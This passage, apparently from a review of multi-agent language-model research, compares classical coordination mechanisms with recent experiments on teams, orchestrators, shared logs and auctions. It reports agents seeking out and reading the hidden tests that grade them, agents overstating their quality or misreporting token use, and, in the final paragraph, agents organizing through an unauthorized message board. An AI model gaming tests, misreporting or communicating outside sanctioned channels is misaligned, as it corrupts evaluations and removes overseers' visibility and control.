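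Separate agents did worst, at 37.0 percent. This supports Lesser and Corkill's view that agents need to compare tentative results to correct each other's errors, although the program that joined the answers didn't take a majority vote, which might have caught some mistakes. Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a leader 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates, from logs of the runs, of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. The share of tasks that failed rose only by a factor of 1.2, from 53.4 percent with one agent to 63.0 percent with separate agents.

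### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once one agent alone solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The figure comes from a formula that they fitted to all 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Let P be the single agent's score and L the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The part of the formula that depends directly on team size is then

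0.040 L − 0.236 P L = (0.040 − 0.236 P) L.

A larger team helps only if the bracketed term is positive, which requires P to be below 0.040/0.236, or 0.17. This threshold is 0.17 standard deviations above the average score, which corresponds to solving about 45 percent of the tasks.

The data hardly fix this threshold, where the bracket changes sign, because the 95 percent interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Results from the same set of tasks also tend to resemble each other, and there were only six sets. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for the 0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, so the term was no longer significant by the usual standard. They describe the saturation effect as their most robust finding, but the term that remained significant was the single agent's score by itself, which means only that teams also do better on tasks that one agent does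 well.

Their direct test is more persuasive. On software repair and command-line jobs, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. Each combination had only 20 problems, though, so the individual scores are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. In the journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

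They also tried three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 solved 45 percent of the tasks alone and 48 percent in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36 to 50 percent, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48 percent. The weaker a model was alone, the more it gained, as the threshold implies. Some of the gain is probably luck, because each team score is the best of four, picked after the results were known. The full formula predicted that a leader with direct messages between workers would be the best arrangement for all three models, but it wasn't the best for any of them.

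Whether a model scores above the 45 percent threshold depends on the task as well as the model. A better model may no longer need a team for last year's software repairs, but may score below 45 percent again on a harder job. Kim and colleagues also measured success within a fixed budget, whereas Mieczkowski and colleagues measured time. Someone who needs results quickly might reasonably choose a team that solves no more tasks but finishes them sooner.

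The best team size is also unsettled. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from the growth in turns that each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. But when they tested teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the best size for web-development teams at about eight, where each agent used the fewest tokens. Total token use still rose with every agent added, so a team of eight cost more to run than a smaller one.

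### Cooperation against the clock

Yang and colleagues recorded cooperation step by step in the game where GPT-5.4 agents scored better without talking. They treat cooperation as meeting four kinds of constraint over time. To mine coal, for example, two agents (participation) must stand next to it (spatial) and mine at the same moment (temporal), each already holding a wooden pickaxe (dependency). Iron and diamonds require three agents and better tools. A piece of wood is worth 1 point, stone 10, coal or iron 25 and a diamond 80.

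The experiment compared silent teams with teams under a leader that messages every worker, waits for the replies and then plans. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over five runs.

| Team | Silent | Under a leader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-5.4 | 809 ± 406 | 267 ± 174 |
| 6 GPT-5.4 | 691 ± 304 | 230 ± 167 |
| 3 GPT-5.4 mini | 147 ± 142 | 39 ± 24 |
| 6 GPT-5.4 mini | 87 ± 35 | 142 ± 89 |
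| 3 Llama 4 Scout | 30 ± 8 | 24 ± 7 |
| 6 Llama 4 Scout | 33 ± 8 | 51 ± 7 |

The three GPT-5.4 agents scored about two thirds lower with a leader than without one. The leader improved their planning, cutting their average shortfall on prerequisites from 0.24 to 0.11. But discussion again took up so much of the time limit that they completed 68 steps instead of 100. The lost final steps would probably have been the most valuable, because by then the agents would have had the tools to mine coal, iron and diamonds.

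A leader helped only the six-agent teams of the weaker models. The gain was larger for GPT-5.4 mini than for Llama, but GPT-5.4 mini's results varied so widely over five runs that its gain could easily be due to chance. Llama's gain was much clearer. In the team of three GPT-5.4 mini agents, the leader made matters worse by giving workers jobs they had no tools for, and the shortfall on prerequisites rose from 0.23 to 0.57.

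Durfee and colleagues' objections to central control matter little with three workers. The problems here were that the leader sometimes didn't know what its workers could do, and everyone waited while it found out. Strong agents had less to gain from instructions, which fits Kim and colleagues' threshold, although the silent teams aren't single agents. Lack of coordination also hurt the silent agents. Six GPT-5.4 agents scored lower than three did, partly because they competed for the same resources.

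### Repairing plans before anyone acts

Yang and colleagues also built a repair method, which lets agents talk only when their plans are likely to fail. It works as follows:

1. Every agent commits to a plan that names the task it is working on.
2. The method groups the plans by task and estimates, for each group, how likely it is to meet each of the four constraints.
3. If an estimate falls below a set threshold, the method opens a channel for that group and names the task and the constraint at risk.
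4. The agents in the channel discuss the problem and revise their plans. They may call in an agent from outside, which interrupts that agent's work.
5. The method then leaves that task alone for a while, so that the agents don't keep meeting about it.

Suppose three agents set out to mine iron and one has no stone pickaxe. Under this method, the three would get a shared channel and a message about the missing tool, so the agent could make a pickaxe before walking to the iron. A central program compares the agents' plans, much as Georgeff's central agent did, whereas in partial global planning the agents compared plans themselves. The central control is modest, because the program detects the problem and leaves the solution to the agents.

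According to Yang and colleagues, repair improved success and constraint satisfaction in both of their games but required more messages and decision time. They show one run in detail, with three GPT-5.4 mini agents under a leader. The agents had been collecting wood although they already had enough to make tools. After the first repair they turned to tools, then collected stone and eventually coal, and their score rose steeply near the end. One run is weak evidence when the scores of similar teams vary as much as those in the table. The method also makes its estimates with simple rules that rely on the game's known requirements.

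### Naming a leader, sharing a file

Naming an agent coordinator doesn't by itself put it in charge. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and most uses of files in 1,902 runs by agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly in teams of up to eight. In some runs, one agent's instructions named it the coordinator. That agent didn't become a centre for messages, and the teams didn't succeed reliably more often. Nobody had told the other agents about the appointment, so the result doesn't count against having a leader that assigns work.

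Corkill and Lesser used organizational structure to keep agents from sending everything to everyone. In language-model teams without such a structure, the number of messages at first grew almost with the square of the number of agents. Most of this growth came from a round of introductions at the start, and the growth levelled off in the largest teams, which had sixteen agents. When eight agents shared a specification that came in four parts, the four agents with no part to work on sent 62 percent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything.

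On that task, Destefanis and Aste cut the agents' output tokens by about 42 percent when they required them to coordinate through shared files, which one agent writes once and many can read. On a task in which each agent owned a step of a chain, the same rule added work, because the agents were already using files for the few things they needed to share. Hearsay-II's blackboard also replaced direct messages with a shared store, and these runs suggest that such a store helps most when many agents need the same information.

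Tests may not measure teamwork cleanly. The agents in Destefanis and Aste's study searched for the hidden tests that would grade them, and in the main runs they could read the tests. Destefanis and Aste repeated the key comparisons in 244 runs with decoys in place of the tests. The agents still searched for the tests in four fifths of these runs, but the results on leaders and files held.

### Identical agents and known dependencies

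Unlike the agents in CDPS, any agent in the experiments of Kim and colleagues and of Mieczkowski and colleagues could have done the whole job, since all had the same model, tools and access to information. A single agent's better performance in those experiments isn't evidence against a team whose members hold different data, such as the aircraft-monitoring stations. A fair comparison with such a team would have to include the work of bringing the data together.

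Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. Mixed teams with a leader scored 12.6 percentage points less, on average, than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. That average is shaky, because they report two different scores, 0.32 and 0.43, for the team of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Mixed teams did better with the weaker model as leader and the stronger ones as workers than with the roles reversed. For example, GPT-5 nano leading GPT-5 workers scored 0.21, while the reverse arrangement scored 0.19. Most of these gaps are small, but they don't support putting the best model in charge. None of this tests specialists, such as agents that know about plumbing and wiring, because a weaker model mostly knows less about everything.

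Mieczkowski and colleagues also specified in advance which functions relied on which, and the system stopped agents from claiming a function too early. The game's rules likewise list what each resource requires, and Decker and Lesser's random problems had a similar limitation. In real work, agents often discover a dependency only when something breaks.

In some of Destefanis and Aste's runs, eight agents each wrote one step of an invoice calculation, and nobody had specified whether to round after every step or only at the end. Three amounts of 1.004 add up to 3.01 if the team rounds once at the end, but 3.00 if it rounds each amount first. The rounding rule fell between two agents' steps, so neither was responsible for it. The teams discussed rounding in all ten runs, never agreed, and failed every time.

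*CooperBench* (2026) tests this on a larger scale, with over 600 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same software. The features look independent but may conflict. Pairs succeeded 30 percent less often, on average, than one agent that wrote both features. *AECP* (2026) summarizes the three main causes found with the benchmark. Agents ignored what a partner had told them about its plans, failed to make changes they had promised, or never shared information needed for a joint decision. Broken promises were especially harmful because the partner had already relied on them. Agents in several classical systems had to report a broken commitment, but a coding agent may not notice that it has broken one.

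It is unknown how often such conflicts arise in ordinary projects. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes another test for pairs of coding agents. Because the researchers chose tasks that require coordination, the test can measure how well agents handle a conflict, but not how common conflicts are. The researchers used code because they can run tests to check whether the parts work together. A jointly written report or an open-ended research project has no such check, so two agents might contradict each other without anybody noticing.

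## Classical mechanisms rebuilt with language models, and the dispute over what carries over

In most experiments on coordination overhead, language-model agents either talked freely or followed a leader, which recent papers often call an orchestrator. Since 2025, several research groups have instead rebuilt mechanisms from the 1980s, mainly the blackboard and bidding. Some also ran the same models under an ordinary orchestrator, so readers can see whether the old design improves on it.

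### A blackboard for requests

A question about data may depend on one or two files among more than a thousand. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues used a blackboard to find them (*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, 2025). Each of their helper agents studies a cluster of related files in advance. When the main agent needs data, it posts a description of it on the blackboard without naming a recipient. Every helper reads the request and decides whether it can help. Those that can help send back the relevant files, loading instructions and a sample of the data. The main agent then writes a program that computes the answer.

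The request works much like a Contract Net announcement, except that there is no award and every willing helper does the work. It is less like Hearsay-II, whose knowledge sources built on each other's hypotheses. These helpers reply on a separate board that only the main agent can read, which keeps them from influencing one another but also from correcting one another's mistakes.

For comparison, Salemi and colleagues had the main agent call the same helpers by name, as an orchestrator does. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the orchestrator averaged 24.0 percent across three benchmarks and the blackboard 28.5 percent. The blackboard also scored higher with the three other models they tried. On one medical question, the orchestrator took a general protein measurement from the wrong file and answered 74 instead of 60, while the blackboard version found the specific score the question asked for. An orchestrator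 has to guess which helper has the relevant knowledge, which is Smith's connection problem.

The blackboard outperformed the orchestrator but cost more. On a sample of 50 questions, it took about as long and cost 1.8 times as much. The orchestrator might have caught up if it had spent the extra money on questioning more helpers.

Hearsay-II also had a scheduler, which chose the next action. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) uses a language model as the scheduler. The agents have no memory of their own and keep the whole discussion on the blackboard. In each round, the scheduler reads the board and picks the agents that should act, such as a planner, a critic, or an agent that deletes redundant messages. The discussion ends when one agent judges that the board contains an answer, or after four rounds.

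Han and Zhang then removed the scheduler and let each agent decide for itself whether to respond. Accuracy hardly changed on three sets of questions, but the agents used between 2.9 and 4.5 times as many tokens. The system as a whole averaged 81.7 percent on six sets of questions, only slightly above the 80.1 percent for one agent that reasoned step by step.

### Working without an orchestrator

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, removed the scheduler and the orchestrator. Their system, DeLM, has a shared log and a queue of tasks. An agent adds a log entry when it establishes a fact, finds that an approach fails, or finishes a piece of work, and it can attach files to the entry. Nobody can edit an entry, so an agent that finds a mistake adds a new one that describes when the mistake occurs. Each task in the queue has an owner and a status.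 The first agent to claim a task gets it, and no agent can hold more than one unfinished task. Each agent works in its own copy of the files and submits a complete solution.

Mao and colleagues built DeLM on two programming tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In both, a main agent can already start and direct subagents, so the researchers could compare DeLM with an orchestrator that used the same model. They used ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work.

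| | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one agent | 71.7% | $9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra with subagents | 71.7% | $25.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra, DeLM with two agents | 85.0% | $13.65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one agent | 81.7% | $20.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with subagents | 80.0% | $30.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, DeLM with two agents | 93.3% | $17.91 |

DeLM beat the orchestrator with both models and cost a little over half as much. In one task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73 percent of its time waiting for its subagents, while DeLM's agents spent 2 percent of their time waiting. The classical objection that a central coordinator becomes a bottleneck applies here, although the cause is waiting rather than heavy traffic.

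The evidence is good but narrow. Mao and colleagues chose the ten tasks because Codex with GPT-6 Astra had taken between 15 minutes and an hour on them, so the sample may favour tasks where Codex did unusually badly. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because there was also a gain with Claude. The orchestrators also got only a one-sentence instruction to use subagents, while DeLM's agents had detailed rules about what to share and when. With four agents, DeLM was even faster but solved 3 to 4 percentage points fewer tasks than with two, because a defect in one shared part could spoil several solutions.

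DeLM's agents choose their own work, as did the slow self-organizing teams in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment. But DeLM's queue and separate copies of the files prevent agents from claiming the same task or overwriting each other's work, problems that hindered those teams. The models and tasks also differ, so the queue and separate copies may not explain the whole difference in results.

### Bidding with a plan

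The Contract Net left the programmer to decide what a bid should contain and how to rank bids. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents bid with a short plan for doing the task. The agents run on four sizes of the open model Qwen3. The auction estimates an agent's cost from its price per token and the length of its plan, and estimates the plan's value partly from the other agents' ratings. The agent with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Cheaper agents may then rewrite their plans, with the help of plans that won or lost similar past auctions, before the final choice.

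The auction cut spending by 35 percent and solved slightly more tasks compared with giving every task to the largest model. Ordinary routers, which choose a model from the task description alone, solved fewer tasks than the largest model or saved little, and often did both. A plan is probably more informative than the description because it shows how the agent has understood the task. The agents reveal their plans, as in partial global planning, but the auction uses them only to help choose one worker, and nobody has to fit them together.

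*Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026) changes the protocol by letting a bidder revise or withdraw a provisional bid after the manager gives it more information, for example about a forecast or the task's priority. Bids in Smith's protocol were binding. Language models write and interpret the messages, and a fixed check then tests whether the proposal meets the requirements.

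### Bidding with a price

A bid in money requires an agent to know its own chances. Suppose a job costs c to attempt, the agent succeeds with probability p, and it pays a penalty L if it fails. The lowest bid that covers its costs is then

(c + (1 − p) × L) / p.

In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chance of success before attempting 93 programming problems. The models solved between 75 and 81 percent, but their average estimates ranged from 61 to 93 percent. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 93 percent and solved 81 percent. Suppose an agent with those figures is paid only when it succeeds, each attempt costs 10 cents, and failure costs $2. It should bid about 59 cents to break even, but its own estimate would lead it to bid about 26 cents. It would win many auctions and lose about 27 cents per job on average. The models also badly underestimated how many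 tokens they would use.

Fradkin and Krishnan then compared a market with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2 Pro that assigned each problem to a worker. The same six workers solved 27 of 50 problems with the router and 23 with the market. An earlier run of the same market had solved 29, so the difference is within the variation between runs. Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports the opposite result from another experiment, in which a leading model managing other models did worse than a market and cost four times as much.

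Agents may also exaggerate on purpose. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, three of which overstated their quality. A manager that always chose the agent with the highest claim got an average quality of 0.55 out of 1, against 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by verified quality. Relying on claims did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly those with many exaggerators and large exaggerations.

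### Selling unfinished work

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of auctions instead of a manager. An agent buys the unfinished work, improves it, and sells it to the next agent. If a finished answer earns 100, a checker who can finish a draft at a cost of 5 might bid 90 for it and keep 5. The agent that wrote the draft at a cost of 10 could then have bid 75 for the notes it used and also kept 5. The agent that gathered the notes therefore earns more if they attract higher bids, although nobody has judged its work directly.

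An earlier proof that such a market finds the best plan assumed that every agent bids against an exact copy of itself. Gemp and colleagues point out that copies would bid each other's profits down to zero, so nobody would have a reason to take part. The market can also fail when there is too little competition. A lone checker can offer the writer almost nothing, so the writer can't cover its costs and leaves, which breaks the chain. In their simulation of translators, this happened with one agent for each step, but the market worked with four slightly different agents for each step.

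Because language models judge their own chances of success badly, Gemp and colleagues trained a small neural network to bid on each agent's behalf. In tests on language tasks, a central model also rated each agent's relevance to the current state of the work from 0 to 10. The table compares the market with a single agent that searches for the information itself. Costs are in US cents per task and include the central model.

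| | News research | Cost | Questions that need two documents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| Market, same small model | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| One agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

In the news test, where agents had access to different collections of documents, the market cost three times as much as a single agent with the same model and did much better. In the other test, it cost eight times as much and did no better. The way the agents learned to bid also mattered. With another training method, the market reached only 40 percent on the news test, below the single agent.

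The comparison that comes closest to equal resource use is a maths test in which the agents had to decide when to stop improving an answer. The market solved 74.8 percent of the problems with 0.28 revisions per problem, and a central orchestrator solved 72.6 percent with 0.24. The difference is statistically significant. But the market's estimates of value came from training on similar problems, while the orchestrator had only a prompt.

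### Coordination or extra information?

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, stress a general problem with such comparisons that Ao and colleagues had raised earlier that year. A new arrangement often gives the agents more information as well as a different way to coordinate, so a better score may come from the information. Salemi's blackboard, for example, uses the same files and helpers as the orchestrator, but the main agent gets more information if more helpers answer each request.

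Nechepurenko and Shuvalov kept the model, tools and prompt template fixed while five different arrangements of agents forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. They found no statistically significant difference between any two arrangements after correcting for multiple comparisons. Coordination alone may have a modest effect on this kind of question, or 100 questions may be too few to measure the effect.

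### The complaint about borrowed words

Some researchers in multi-agent systems think that most language-model teams ignore the classical work. La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that developers train each model alone to answer users, so the agents cooperate only because a script or an orchestrator passes one model's output to another. Many supposed teams have several models answer separately and then take a vote. Few agents work independently at the same time, so researchers rarely deal with the old problem of an agent that receives new data before it has finished with the last batch. La Malfa and colleagues also object that natural language is an inefficient and ambiguous way to communicate. They would prefer structured messages such as those of KQML, a language from the 1990s that marks each message as a question, a statement or another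 kind of act.

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, objects to the new names, arguing that people often use "agentic AI" for what the field has long called intelligent agents, and so overlook its work on communication languages, negotiation, trust and reputation. Prakash's experiment supports this point, since reputation systems already existed to deal with agents that vouch for themselves. DeLM, however, addresses one of La Malfa and colleagues' complaints, because its agents work independently and react to one another's results as they arrive.

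Wooldridge's 2026 talk is more hopeful. It cites Google DeepMind's co-Scientist, a team of language-model agents, as an example of a system with exactly the structure that researchers imagined decades ago. Wooldridge also co-wrote the critique with La Malfa, but the two positions are compatible because language models can revive the original aim while many of the people who use them neglect the methods.

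The critics mainly disagree with those who expect language agents to infer from conversation what formal protocols had to specify. *Contemporary Agent Technology* examines the grounds for this expectation. In a classical knowledge-based system, a programmer can add a fact to an explicit store and look it up later. A language model has no such store, and a fact in a prompt lasts only as long as the conversation. However, it can respond to messages that no programmer foresaw, though nobody can look inside it to see how it understood them. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) take a middle view in *Multi-Agent Systems*, arguing that language models add high-level reasoning but classical methods are still needed for reliable control and theoretical guarantees.

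According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, language models break the assumptions of classical theories because their outputs are random, their messages have no guaranteed form, and meanings drift as agents pass messages on. How much this matters for a given system depends on which of those assumptions it relies on.

### A known list of options

Asynchronous backtracking can detect that a problem has no solution only because each variable has a finite list of values. An agent that writes a paragraph can always write another, so it can never prove that none would fit. This difficulty comes from the task, not the language model. A human architect faces it too, and the house-design example from 1989 was already open-ended.

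Contracting requires a set of possible workers but not a list of possible answers. Gemp and colleagues' central model uses this by giving each agent one of eleven scores, whatever text the agents have produced, so choosing the next worker becomes a small problem with known options. The text itself remains open-ended, so the system needs a separate stopping rule, such as Han and Zhang's limit of four rounds.

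### Messages with a fixed meaning

A message can go wrong in its form or its meaning. Code can check the form and request a correction, but checking the meaning is harder. Suppose an agent reports that a program "probably fails on empty files". A second agent summarizes this as "fails on empty files", and a third concludes that the team mustn't use the program. Each step looks reasonable, but together they drop the doubt and add a restriction.

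Formal languages only partly solved this. KQML specified what kind of act a message performed, but agents also needed a shared vocabulary for the contents, called an ontology, which someone had to write for every subject. Language models can start talking without one, which is an advantage when the subject is new.

DeLM combines the two approaches. Each entry has a declared type, and entries for facts and failures have separate fields for the evidence and the conditions under which they hold. The rest is ordinary language. Agents can check the original entry and its files instead of relying on a summary, which should limit drift.

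### Following the protocol

The classical algorithms can accommodate random choices. Asynchronous backtracking lets an agent start with any value, and the distributed stochastic algorithm depends on chance. But the proofs fail when an agent follows the rules only some of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, independently, completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. The guidance experiments are consistent with this, since a full procedure sometimes produced worse results than a few helper functions.

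Most of the rebuilt systems avoid the problem by running the protocol in code. DeLM's queue grants the claims, the auction rules determine the winners and payments, and the extended Contract Net uses a fixed check. The models decide what to write and, in some systems, whether to take part. This is close to Smith's original design, so the classical results about the protocol still hold, but they don't guarantee the quality of the work.

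### Kept commitments

A language-model agent that breaks a promise without noticing can't report it, as the classical theories require.

Prakash proposes a contract that accompanies each task and states its objective, budget and deadline. Suppose a contract allows 6,000 tokens and the worker uses 8,200. The manager's software marks the result as a violation, keeps the output, and lets the manager decide whether to accept it. The software checks the result only when it arrives, so the manager gets no warning beforehand that a report will be late. A worker can also misreport its token use.

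DeLM deals better with agents that stop. Its software tracks whether each agent is still running and shows this to the others. If an agent stops before finishing its task, any agent that needs the result can build it. With such status reports, Jennings's monitoring agent would not have waited endlessly for a diagnosis. But the software can't detect whether an agent that is still running has misunderstood what it promised.

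### A goal from the designer

Designers of language-model teams, like those of most early systems, give all the agents a common goal. But they state it in words, and the agents work out the smaller goals themselves. La Malfa and colleagues regard this as normal for agents, which receive high-level goals that may require tasks nobody anticipated. But it means two agents with the same instruction can end up pursuing different goals.

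Markets deliberately relax the assumption. Gemp and colleagues' agents each try to maximize their own profit, and prices are supposed to make this useful to the customer. This depends on competition, and Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding for future work. Agents may also form a group that nobody planned. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents OpenAI was testing in July had organized themselves through an unauthorized message board.
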